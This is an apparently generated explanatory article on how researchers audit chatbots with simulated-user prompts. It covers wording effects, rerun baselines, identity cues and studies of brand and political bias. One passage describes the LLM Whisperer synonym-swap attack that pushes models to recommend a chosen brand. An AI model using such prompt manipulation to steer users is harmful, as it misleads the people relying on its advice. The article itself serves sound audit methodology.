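# Auditing generative AI platforms with prompts as simulated users

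## What a prompt audit is and what it measures

A prompt audit tests an AI system from the outside. The auditor writes prompts that differ in planned ways, sends them to a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, and compares the answers. Researchers, regulators and journalists use these audits to find out which products, parties, sources or institutions a chatbot favours, and for which users, usually without access to the company's code. Prompt audits are a type of algorithm audit, which *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output.

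In an invented example, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot recommends different laptops to students and pensioners. The *request*, or underlying need, is always help with choosing a laptop for about 800 euros. The auditor phrases it in three ways, called *wordings*, and puts one of two sentences before each, "I'm a first-year student" or "I'm a retired teacher". This sentence is the *identity cue*, the part of the prompt that signals who is asking. The cue and the request together make a *simulated user*, a stand-in for a person with certain traits and needs. Three wordings and two cues give six *conditions*. The auditor sends each of the six prompts ten times, always in a new conversation, and each submission with its answer is one *run*. After sixty runs, the auditor counts the answers that put a certain brand first.

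| Wording (invented figures) | Student, 10 runs each | Retired teacher, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| "Which laptop should I buy for 800 euros?" | 8 | 3 |
| "Recommend a laptop, budget 800 euros." | 5 | 5 |
| "What's the best laptop under 800 euros?" | 5 | 4 |
| All wordings | 18 of 30 | 12 of 30 |

A headline saying that the chatbot promotes the brand to 60% of students and 40% of pensioners would rest on a gap of six answers. Five of those come from the first wording, and with ten runs in a cell, chance alone could easily move any count by two. Most of the method's difficulties stem from not knowing whether such a pattern reflects the platform or the auditor's choice of words.

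Real audits have the same structure but more parts. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) gave language models a start-up pitch and varied the founder across two genders, six origin groups, three names for each combination of gender and origin, two levels of education and three university countries. The study ran each of the resulting 216 conditions 25 times, so each test of a model took 5,400 calls.

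### Two ancestors

Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, trace the audit design to the 1970s, when economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audits to detect racial discrimination in housing. Some audits send trained testers to landlords or employers in person, while others, called correspondence studies, send matched fictitious written applications that differ in one trait.

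In the best-known of these studies, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They gave half of the résumés White-sounding names and the other half African American-sounding names. Applicants with White names needed about 10 résumés to get one callback, while the others needed about 15. Because they assigned the names at random, differences in qualifications could not explain the gap. To check that the names signaled race, they picked distinctive ones from Massachusetts birth records, asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many people did not read as expected. Even so, they noted that, strictly speaking, they had measured the effect of how a name sounds,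 which is a little different from the effect of race.

That study's results apply to a labour market as a whole, not to any one employer. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters partly addressed this limitation in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* by testing the same firms repeatedly. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies, for up to 125 jobs at each. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a contact by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the gap varied widely between firms. The data were strong enough to identify 23 companies as discriminating, with at most 5% of them expected to be false positives. A prompt audit usually targets one named company from the start.

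The second ancestor is the platform audit. Sandvig and colleagues argued that researchers should turn the audit study on search engines, video sites and other online intermediaries. Since a handful of firms dominate these markets, they expected such audits to resemble investigative reporting more than a survey of landlords. They set out five designs:

- In a *code audit*, researchers obtain the algorithm itself and examine it.
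- In a *noninvasive user audit*, they ask ordinary users what the platform showed them, or collect it with the users' consent.
- In a *scraping audit*, they send the platform repeated queries without acting like users.
- In a *sock puppet audit*, computer programs pose as users, typically through fake accounts.
- In a *crowdsourced audit*, recruited people do what the programs would have done.

Sandvig and colleagues doubted that reading code would reveal much, because a complicated algorithm may misbehave only in combination with particular data. They liked sock puppets because the researcher controls each false user's traits, including ones that real people are reluctant to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. They still preferred crowdsourcing, largely because US computer-misuse law seemed to forbid sock puppets, which became common anyway. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits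 of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) uses language models to operate the accounts, browsing as the invented person might.

*DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) applies the sock puppet method to chatbots, as does a system that the campaign group AI Forensics built for Microsoft's Copilot. An earlier investigation had found factual errors in 30% of the chatbot's answers about German and Swiss elections, but people had done most such work by hand. AI Forensics' *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines (AALLM)* (2024) explains that researchers wrote 119 prompt templates, 92 of them with a blank, and 512 fillers such as countries, topics and organisations. Filling the blanks and translating the results for five countries and five languages gave 11,164 prompts. A program typed these into Copilot through an automated browser, using proxy servers to make each request appear to come from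 the right country, and saved the answers with their cited sources. Apart from location and language, almost everything about the simulated user is in the prompt.

### When the user shrinks to a prompt

On a video site, an auditor can build a sock puppet account's history of clicks and follows before watching the recommendations. In the laptop audit, the model receives the description of the person and the question together, in a few lines of text. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) separates the two cleanly by putting a sentence such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional" directly before a task whose text never changes. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) requires all variants to share the same base text word for word. This is impossible when the cue is a dialect or a style of writing, because the cue is then in the wording itself. In that case, the auditor can only require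 that the versions mean the same thing.

Editing a prompt to change who is asking also changes the string of words that the model processes, and language models react to small changes of wording that no reader would think important. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a "compound treatment". They took 919 patient descriptions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and swapped the patient's gender. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed in 14.1% of cases, and chance could account for the difference between the two rates. Anyone who had only swapped the gender would have reported sensitivity to gender. The same approach did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so not every effect disappears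 under this comparison.

An employer may also react to a résumé's phrasing. Bertrand and Mullainathan could largely ignore this because they spread the names over thousands of résumés and hundreds of employers, so quirks of phrasing averaged out. A prompt audit with three wordings and one model has much less to average over.

The same prompt can also get different answers, because a chatbot normally picks its words partly by chance and, if it searches the web, the results may change from one hour to the next. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 shopping questions that real people had typed into chatbots and sent each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with some search results. They compared the recommended products by *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of items two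 lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Repeats of the same question scored 0.421 on average for AI Overviews, 0.287 for Gemini and 0.178 for ChatGPT. The true values are somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. Still, two ChatGPT answers to one question had about as little in common as a ChatGPT answer and an AI Overview.

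This difference between identical submissions is the *rerun baseline*. A gap between students and pensioners means little unless it exceeds this baseline. Earlier résumé audits couldn't measure it, because researchers couldn't send one employer the same résumé 25 times and count the callbacks, but prompt audits can.

### What counts as a recommendation

Few chatbots are sold as recommender systems, so auditors look for *recommendation-like behaviour*, meaning answers that name, rank, cite or endorse some options over others, whether or not the user asked for advice. A reply does this if it lists four laptops, describes two parties' housing policies but leaves out a third's, gives five universities as examples of good engineering schools, or links to a newspaper and a government site in response to a question about vaccines.

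*Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) describes language models as "emergent choice architects". Somebody decides what goes where on a shop's shelves or in a search engine's ranking, whereas a chatbot puts together a short list when someone asks. There is no inventory to inspect, so the only way to learn which brands appear is to collect answers.

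Counting the brand names in answers doesn't measure how strongly each answer recommends a product, which can differ as much as the choice of product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found a first-person preference ("my pick would be ...") in 79% of the ChatGPT answers that named a product, compared with 7% of Gemini's and 2% of AI Overviews'.

An auditor's prompt can also create the behaviour it is meant to measure. About one in six answers in that study named no product or brand, but a model asked for a top five will nearly always name five. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing, and whether the model was asked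 to rate or rank the applicants made a difference comparable in size to the demographic effects.

### From the prompt to the answer

A consumer product does much more than pass the prompt to a model and return its reply. The laptop question can illustrate the steps in between.

Before the question reaches the model, the provider or a developer adds a *system prompt* to it, a set of instructions that the user usually does not see. On a retailer's website, the system prompt might include an instruction to favour certain stock. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) notes that chatbot plugins from outside suppliers run on more than 10,000 websites, and that developers train models to give the system prompt precedence over the user. An operator's sales goal can therefore reach the customer as fluent, friendly advice. If the user has an account, a memory function may also add facts from earlier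 conversations, such as that the user edits video. The provider also decides which of its models will answer, and ChatGPT does not show logged-out visitors which one it used. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues asked, the chatbot named a model, but they could not check whether the answer was correct.

Then the system may search the web. When the same researchers queried ChatGPT through its developer interface (API), where the search results are visible, a search returned about 37 pages on average and the answer cited about three. The model writes its text from all this material and from the associations between brands, people and uses that it learned in training. Filters may then block or replace the text, which matters more for questions about elections than for questions about laptops. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* points out that auditors have no access to the companies' moderation decisions.

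An auditor also has to decide whether an ad shown beside an answer, such as one for a laptop, counts as part of the answer. According to *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026), ChatGPT's advertising system uses a language model to work out what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places the sponsored items. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks an ad continue the conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that the ads reached 89 countries and had drawn over 100,000 advertisers so far.

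Finally, two auditors looking at the same screen could honestly report different source lists, because AI Overviews show sources both in the text and in a side panel. The panel lists more domains, an average of 5.8 against 4.9 in the text.

*Caught in the Cascade* (Neumann and Singh, 2025) argues that auditing misses most of this. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) had divided audits into those of the company's governance, the trained model and the finished application. Neumann and Singh see a gap between the last two, where memory, system prompts, knowledge bases and safety filters sit. In their example, a user tells a mental-health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The memory layer adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, the work theme triggers a workplace counselling protocol in the therapeutic guidelines, and the safety filter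 combines these signals and escalates the case as possible burnout. Testing the model would show that it recognises distress, and testing the application would show the escalation, but neither would show how a passing remark became a high-priority case. The layers are also ranked, so a platform rule can override a developer's instruction, which can override a user's preference, and the people responsible for one layer often cannot see the others.

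The example is hypothetical and the paper measures nothing, so it does not show how large these effects are. The paper also seems a little too pessimistic about audits of the finished product. Prompts entered through the consumer app pass through every active layer, so the answers reflect the layers' combined effect. The auditor cannot tell from the answers alone how much each layer contributed.

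Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ran every chatbot query in a logged-out session with a fresh browser profile. This keeps runs independent but also leaves the chatbot's memory empty, so their results describe what a user with no history gets. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* points out that assistants increasingly keep names, style and past conversations, so a one-question audit captures a cue only on its first appearance. Some auditors test a copy of the chatbot or its API instead of the product itself. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that a copy may not match the real chatbot, and *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) found that API results are an unreliable guide to the app.

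### Three things an audit may be after

Auditors often write that a chatbot "recommends" something without saying which of three quite different claims they mean. The claims need different prompts.

One is about the *default answer*, which is what a person typically gets from an ordinary question with no special detail. Sometimes there is a clear default. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) asked three language models for their top five brands in four kinds of skincare product, between 5 and 30 times per model and language. In English, the leading brand, such as CeraVe for moisturiser, appeared in every list. This is compatible with the low overlap between ChatGPT's repeated shopping answers, because two lists of five that share only one brand have a Jaccard similarity of one ninth, about 0.11, even if that brand appears every time. A default is therefore best reported as how often each option appears.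 The invented laptop audit could not measure a default because every prompt had an identity cue. Without a condition that leaves the cue out, nobody can tell whether the chatbot moved students towards the brand or pensioners away from it.

Another claim concerns the range of answers that users can get if they ask differently, say more about themselves or simply ask again. To map how answers vary with wording, the auditor needs several wordings rather than one standard prompt. In the shopping study, ChatGPT showed an average of 2.65 source domains for one request and 5.56 for three identical requests combined. If we take the laptop table at face value, a retired teacher who used the first wording had a 30% chance of seeing the brand on top, and about a two-in-three chance of seeing it there at least once in three tries. That would reassure an auditor who wants to know whether information is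 available at all, but perhaps not one who wants to know what most people see, since most people probably ask once.

The third target is *platform policy*, meaning a rule or design choice by the provider rather than a pattern that nobody planned. Sandvig and colleagues describe an example of each. American Airlines owned SABRE, the reservation system that travel agents used, and its staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen. The system began to list American's own flights first, even when they were longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. On YouTube in 2012, some uploaders found that they could get their clips recommended after popular news videos by marking them as "responses" and using their cleavage as the thumbnail. YouTube's designers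 did not intend the recommender to associate politics with cleavage, but it would have done so if these uploaders had gained full control of its recommendations.

An outside tester who only counted recommendations would have found a lopsided pattern in both cases without learning the cause. Likewise, a gap between the laptops recommended to students and to pensioners might come from an instruction in the system prompt or from thousands of web reviews that call one brand ideal for college. The sixty answers could look the same either way, so the auditor needs other evidence to blame a policy.

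## Choosing the requests and their wording

The invented laptop audit used three wordings of one request, and nobody checked whether students or pensioners ask that way. Auditors usually want to know what answers people get, and people ask about laptops in thousands of ways, many of them longer, vaguer or worse spelled than a researcher's prompts. The prompts in an audit are therefore a sample, like the respondents in an opinion poll. The auditor first picks the requests and then the wordings for each, and either choice can skew the results. For example, an unbalanced list of political topics can make a chatbot look partisan, and one unlucky wording can make it seem to favor a brand.

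### Where prompts come from

The quickest way to get prompts is to invent them. Invented prompts give the auditor full control, which makes them good for checking whether a measuring instrument works. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study of how people phrase requests for advice, used ten invented prompts for such a check. Some were full of product specifications and others described the user's own situation. The authors wrote down in advance how their software should score each type, and all four predictions held. They add that this shows only that the scores move in the right direction, not how accurate they are on real messages. An audit that uses only invented prompts has a similar limitation, because it describes how a chatbot answers researchers rather than real users.

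Templates turn a few phrasings into many prompts with little effort. The 11,164 prompts in the AI Forensics audit of Copilot use only 119 phrasings, not counting translations, so a quirk in one template affects 94 prompts on average.

Auditors can also have a language model rewrite each question. This produces varied wordings in seconds, but they may not sound like anything a real user would write. In *LLM Whisperer* (Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues, 2024), ChatGPT rephrased a question about the best pressure cooker, and one version began "I'm curious to know your preference for the pressure cooker".

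Logs of real conversations contain what people type, including spelling mistakes, but they cover only people who used the service that kept them. Weighting the users to match the population would not fully solve this. *Whose Personae?* (2025) argues that representativeness should be checked separately from *ecological validity*, the degree to which a test's results hold in ordinary use, because people with the right demographics may still use a chatbot differently outside the experiment.

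### IssueBench: from chat logs to templates

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) combined logs and templates on a large scale to find out which stance language models take when people ask for help with writing about political issues. It started with 1.77 million opening messages from conversations in five datasets. One dataset came from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free on Hugging Face, a website for machine-learning developers. Another came from ChatGPT users who shared their conversations through a browser plugin. The sample therefore probably leans towards enthusiasts.

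Filters for language and for telltale words such as "python" cut the set to 408,100 messages. The researchers checked GPT-4's judgement against 1,000 messages they had labelled by hand, then used it to pick out 32,100 messages about political issues. They grouped these by topic with clustering software, threw out groups of spam or very toxic messages, and wrote down one issue for each remaining group. This gave them 212 issues, from "the Yugoslav Wars" to "the regulation of cryptocurrency".

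The wordings came from the 8,700 messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students replaced the topic of each message with a blank and removed anything that gave the request a slant, but kept the spelling and punctuation. A request for "a positive poeem about trump getting indicted" became "write me a poeem about [ISSUE]". Removing duplicates left 3,916 templates. Each issue has a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". Combining every template with every version of every issue gives 2.49 million prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers per prompt from each of eight models.

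With this many wordings, the result no longer depends on any single one. Röttger and colleagues define a model as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its answers across the templates take the same stance. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a default stance on 180 of the 212 neutrally worded issues, and on 111 of these it leaned clearly for or against.

Removing slants gives the researchers control, but some real requests are slanted, such as the one for a cheerful poem about Trump's indictment. The default stance therefore describes only how a model responds to users who keep their opinions to themselves. Combining every template with every issue also produces prompts that probably nobody would send, such as a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about domestic violence. *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026), which extends IssueBench to other open-ended tasks,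 found that prompts written entirely by a language model scored as high for realism as real ones and gave more accurate estimates of a model's stance than templates did.

The choice of issues also limits the conclusions. To test for partisanship, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with Democratic and Republican voters on a US website where people vote on political questions. The models were closer to the Democrats on 17 of 20 issues. The researchers used those 20 because they appeared in both the study and the website, and they say it is unclear whether the issues represent US politics as a whole.

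### When a paraphrase asks for something else

Lin and colleagues sent two of ChatGPT's pressure-cooker questions to Gemma, a small open model from Google, 1,000 times each, and looked for the brand Instant Pot near the start of the answers. It never appeared there when the question asked for good cooking performance, durable construction and convenience, but always did when the question mentioned features "such as multiple cooking presets or a digital display". Instant Pot is known for electric cookers with presets and displays, while many pressure cookers are plain pots for the stove, so Gemma may simply have answered each question as asked. The researchers had told ChatGPT to rephrase and "add details", and the added details changed what kind of cooker the question asked for.

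*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) separates *cosmetic* rewordings, which keep the user's need the same, from those that change it. The researchers, who work for the company Unusual, took about 20 commercial questions, such as which customer-management software (CRM) to buy, and reworded each in about five ways. Changing "best CRM" to "top CRM" is cosmetic, while changing "CRM" to "CRM for SaaS startup under 50 people" adds a constraint. The researchers sent all versions to OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search on and compared the lists of recommended brands by Jaccard similarity.

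| Comparison | Average similarity of brand lists |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, same model | 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model |
| Same prompt, OpenAI model against Anthropic model | 0.33 |
| Cosmetic rewording | 0.288 |
| Different region, language or level of detail | 0.135 |

A chatbot should recommend different software to a start-up and a multinational, so the figure of 0.135 is not a fault in itself. The figure for cosmetic rewording is more troubling, since a change such as "best" to "top" seems to alter the list about as much as switching to another company's model. Jack and colleagues suspect that this happens in the search step, where a slightly different query brings up different pages and therefore different brands. Setting the models to reason for longer changed the similarity between paraphrases by at most 0.05.

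Still, 0.288 probably overstates the problem. The cosmetic group includes changes such as replacing "recommend a CRM" with "compare top CRMs", which turns a request for one product into a request for several. If one answer names a single brand and the other names that brand and four more, their similarity is only 0.2, although they agree. The rerun baseline also came from a different set of 50 questions.

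### Testing whether two wordings are equivalent

Software can estimate how close two sentences are in meaning by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. ChatGPT's paraphrases in *LLM Whisperer* scored much closer to each other than questions about different products did, but this is a weak test of whether they mean the same thing. Lin and colleagues also read the prompts and removed any that did not paraphrase each other, yet they did not remove the pressure-cooker pair.

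Another option is to ask people. Lin and colleagues recruited 845 participants to test whether people would notice an attack that swaps a few words in a prompt for synonyms. Each participant saw either an original prompt or an altered one, rated its clarity, its apparent bias and how likely they were to use it, and then rated an answer to it. Because a small study can easily miss a real difference, the researchers used an equivalence test, which requires the data to rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. The two versions were equivalent in 42 of 48 comparisons. But no participant saw them side by side, so the result shows that altered prompts look normal, not that they ask for the same thing. For example, one swap in the wider set changed "diverse gaming options" to "dissimilar gaming options".

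In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested whether models agree with stereotypes. They wrote five questions, including "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?" They avoided words such as "true" and "acceptable", which would have turned a question about agreement into one about facts or morals.

Pairs of logically opposed statements allow a stricter test of consistency. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked models about moral dilemmas in two forms, "They should do this" and "They should not do this". Anyone who agrees with the first statement has to disagree with the second, so Elkins and Chun knew in advance which answers would be consistent. A person can reject both statements without contradiction by holding that the action is allowed but not required. But when human coders read 198 of the answers, they found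 only one that took this position.

Requests for recommendations rarely have such a logical opposite. A rough substitute is to ask whether a competent human adviser would have reason to answer the two versions differently. A salesperson would have a reason in the pressure-cooker case but hardly any when "top" replaces "best".

### How much equivalent wordings change the answers

Gan and colleagues asked eight models their five questions about each of 200 stereotypes, for 1,600 combinations of model and statement. In 17.1% of these, at least one wording changed the answer. To measure how often answers change without rewording, the researchers sent the identical prompt three times for 320 of the combinations, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The answer still changed in 20 of them (6.3%). When they compared three different wordings instead, the answer changed in 10.5% on average,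 so more than half of these changes would have appeared without any rewording.

Rewording added 4.25 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from about 1 to 7.5. Accounting for the data coming from only eight models widened the interval to between just below zero and 9 points.

Small changes in single answers can still change a model's overall result. The share of stereotypes endorsed varied across the five questions by 5 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. The ranking of the models changed much less, and the same model had the lowest share under every wording. An auditor who used only one of these questions could probably have identified the least biased model, but could not have said how biased it was.

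In a larger part of the study, Gan and colleagues also varied the task, the tone, the role they gave the model and the person they attributed the stereotype to. They took the average over 360 templates as the target and asked how close an audit with only 200 answers per model would come to it. Spending all 200 answers on one template missed the target by 10.6 points on average. Drawing 200 random combinations of template and statement reduced the error to 1.9 points, and spreading the answers evenly over all 18 conditions reduced it only slightly further, to 1.75 points. However, the target gives every condition equal weight, and people probably use some of these kinds of prompt far more than others.

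*LLM Whisperer* (June 2024; presented at a conference in April 2025) reports a much larger effect from the synonym attack, in which swapping synonyms raised the share of answers mentioning a chosen target by up to 78 percentage points. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) correctly cites this figure as an upper bound but omits the average.

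Lin and colleagues found the maximum by searching. For each question and target, their software scored every combination of synonyms, 6,144 for one question, and kept the one that seemed most likely to produce the target. Even with this selection, the average gain for brands was only 0.43 to 2.05 points, depending on the model. They left out brands that the original prompt never produced or already produced more than half the time, and all six models were small and open. An auditor who writes "top" instead of "best" should expect a change nearer the average for any one brand. Small changes for individual brands are compatible with the large changes in the CRM lists, because Jaccard similarity counts every brand that enters or leaves a list.

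Negation had larger average effects. Elkins and Chun put 14 dilemmas to 16 models, 30 times in each form. One dilemma was whether a hospital should override a patient's refusal of treatment. They counted either agreeing with "should" or disagreeing with "should not" as support for the action. Four small open models supported it 24% of the time when the statement used "should" and 77% of the time when it used "should not", so they disagreed with about three quarters of the statements either way. An auditor who used only one form would have mistaken a habit of disagreeing for a moral view. A more complicated negative wording raised support to 100%, but it changed more than the negation. Commercial models were mostly steadier, though agreement between models fell from 73% to 59% when the researchers added "not".

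### Prompts that give away the test

Some wordings reveal what the auditor is testing for. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025), Gao and Kreiss tested which pronouns six open models associate with physical traits such as a moustache or long hair. They varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it included an instruction typical of tests. One version began "The word that immediately comes to mind", and another replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun".

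Gao and Kreiss found that signs that a prompt was a test made the models use "they" more and "he" less. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change), this shift averaged about 0.5 for most models. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction. Gao and Kreiss also made the gender theme more obvious in two published tests of gender bias, which changed the bias scores and sometimes reversed their direction.

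Some of the shift occurs because the model is following an instruction to give a pronoun rather than a word. That does not explain why asking for a *gendered* pronoun would increase the use of "they". Gao and Kreiss suggest that models may have learned cautious answers from fairness tests in their training data, or from training that rewards socially desirable answers. They do not claim that the models detect that they are being tested. In an audit of recommendations, the simulated user should therefore ask for a laptop without raising the topic of discrimination.

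### Forced choices

Many audits make the model choose between fixed options because the answers are easy to count. Röttger and colleagues object that multiple-choice questions are very different from what people ask chatbots, and that models often express different stances when they can write freely.

A forced choice can also exaggerate small differences. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another, with "she" making up the rest. The probabilities barely differ, but if the model always picks the likelier word, its answer changes from "he" to "she". Gao and Kreiss found larger effects of wording when they counted chosen pronouns than when they used the probabilities.

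Counting answers only as agreement or disagreement also hides refusals and hedges. Elkins and Chun had people sort a sample of answers into five categories, which kept these separate from yes and no. Compared with these labels, the simple count overstated support for the proposed actions by 38%. In 13% of the sample, the model's reasoning contradicted its stated decision.

Gan and colleagues found a similar split when they required both a choice and a short explanation. The two disagreed in 34.2% of 7,959 answers, nearly always because the model picked the stereotyped option and then gave an explanation that did not endorse it. Some of these mismatches may not be contradictions, because some of the tasks asked which of two sentences was more natural, and one can find a sentence natural without believing it. But the format does affect how models compare. When the researchers turned the same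 200 stereotypes into four kinds of task, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once.

### Leading questions and other languages

A leading question mentions the answer the user seems to want. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) gave models from five families a choice between two options, such as which of two groups of people to save. It added a hint in favour of one option and, in a separate run, the same hint in favour of the other. A typical hint was "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of a group. Across three sets of questions, the hints shifted the choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average.

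In an extreme case, the model DeepSeek chose one answer 47% of the time without a hint. Adding one sentence about what "a helpful and thoughtful AI assistant" would favour lowered this to 2% or raised it to 95%, depending on the direction of the hint.

Hints often shifted a model's answers more easily in one direction than in the other. In two of the three sets, this happened in roughly 40% of the cases that looked neutral without a hint. In the set about saving lives, 17.7% of the statistically significant effects went against the hint. An auditor therefore cannot correct for a leading question by subtracting a standard amount, and has to ask versions that lean each way.

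When a writing request is slanted, the response mostly shows how well the model follows instructions, and an audit would be wrong to report it as the model's own opinion. GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently in favour of 167 of IssueBench's 212 issues when the prompt called for a positive text, and consistently against 197 when it called for a negative one. The model's default stance still had an effect, since the more positively it wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a negative text.

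Translating a prompt often changes more than the wording, because the language also suggests something about the user. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) used 36,000 prompts in English and Chinese to ask models from the US and China to write about 60 political issues. On issues related to China, especially sovereignty and human rights, the prompt's language influenced the stance more than the developer's country did. On US governance and foreign policy, the developer's country predicted the stance better. A question about software asked in French may also lead the chatbot to French websites, and a French speaker may well want French products. IssueBench kept only English messages, so its templates cannot show how people phrase these requests in other languages.

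### Findings that survive rewording

Some effects are too large or too regular for phrasing to explain. Blandfort and colleagues found a rerun baseline of 1.1 to 2.5 points for prompts without hints, and the effects of the hints were 5 to 14 times as large. These effects persisted when the researchers rephrased the prompts and when they compared the hints with irrelevant sentences of similar grammar.

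Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, found a smaller effect that also persisted when the question was reworded. They gave models everyday dilemmas and either stated the gender and race of the people involved or hid this information in a logic puzzle that the model had to solve. When the information was hidden, switches to the option that harmed the person described rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while switches in the person's favour rose by only 0.9 points. The same asymmetry appeared in a follow-up with six models and three wordings of the question. Because the wordings varied only the final question, the follow-up cannot rule out an effect of the puzzle's own text. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, moved in the opposite direction to the average.

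An effect of 4.4 points can remain measurable despite the effects of wording because the researchers compared two conditions that shared the same question. If a phrasing makes the model harsher by about the same amount in both conditions, the difference between them barely changes. Wording effects don't cancel out this way in a plain rate, such as how often a chatbot recommends a brand. But a difference can also depend on wording. In the invented laptop audit, nearly the whole gap came from one wording, so the comparison needs to be repeated across several wordings, with the number chosen on statistical grounds.

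### Fixing the prompts in advance

The synonym attack shows what can happen when someone chooses a wording after seeing its effect. An auditor who tries twenty phrasings and publishes the most striking answer does the same search by hand, perhaps without noticing. Auditors can avoid this by writing down the requests, wordings and comparisons before collecting any answers, as Gan and colleagues did with their conditions. Pilot runs are still useful for finding prompts that a model misreads or refuses, as long as the auditor leaves the pilot answers out of the final count.

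A fixed set of prompts can still be a poor sample. In their study of paraphrases, Jack and colleagues point out that commercial services already track how often chatbots mention a brand by sending the same few prompts at regular intervals. The services then present the result as the brand's overall visibility. If a service also keeps its prompts secret, its customers cannot tell how much of the score comes from the phrasing. *Whose Personae?* recommends that researchers who use simulated people generated by a language model publish the complete dataset instead of selected examples. If auditors did the same, readers could check whether one odd template produced the main result.

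Auditors can change a plan made in advance if they report the change. Lin and colleagues registered their user study before running it and added the equivalence tests later. They disclosed this in a footnote and explained that the tests gave a more complete picture, so readers can decide how much weight to give the 42 equivalent comparisons.

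## Telling the system who is asking

In the invented laptop audit, the auditor told the chatbot who was asking with a sentence such as "I'm a retired teacher." The auditor could instead have given the chatbot a first name common among people in their seventies, saved a fact about the user in its memory, or asked the question at the end of a chat about pensions. To signal race or region, the auditor could have written the request in a dialect. Most audits use only one of these identity cues and report the result as the effect of the trait. That is valid only if all the cues for a trait have the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* and found that cues for the same trait often have different effects.

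### Stated traits

The most direct cue names the trait, as in "I am a Christian". Auditors like it because only a few words change between conditions and the model is unlikely to misread them. But people very rarely mentioned such traits outright in the chatbot conversations that Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) studied in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*. Personal information in general is far more common. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Using a language model to classify the 1.24 million messages, they found personal information of some kind in 34.5% of them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the most common disclosures were locations, details about family or friends, and health information. People who treated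 ChatGPT as a companion revealed something personal in more than 35% of turns, compared with 18% to 20% for those who used it as an adviser or assistant.

A user who mentions their age when asking about laptops probably thinks their age matters. Stating a trait in a prompt can therefore work as a request for a tailored answer, which an auditor may not have intended.

### Names

Tonneau and colleagues put a line in the style of a saved memory, such as "User name is Tyrone", before each question. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI, reported that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of real chats at the time, and that the name was the most common single memory.

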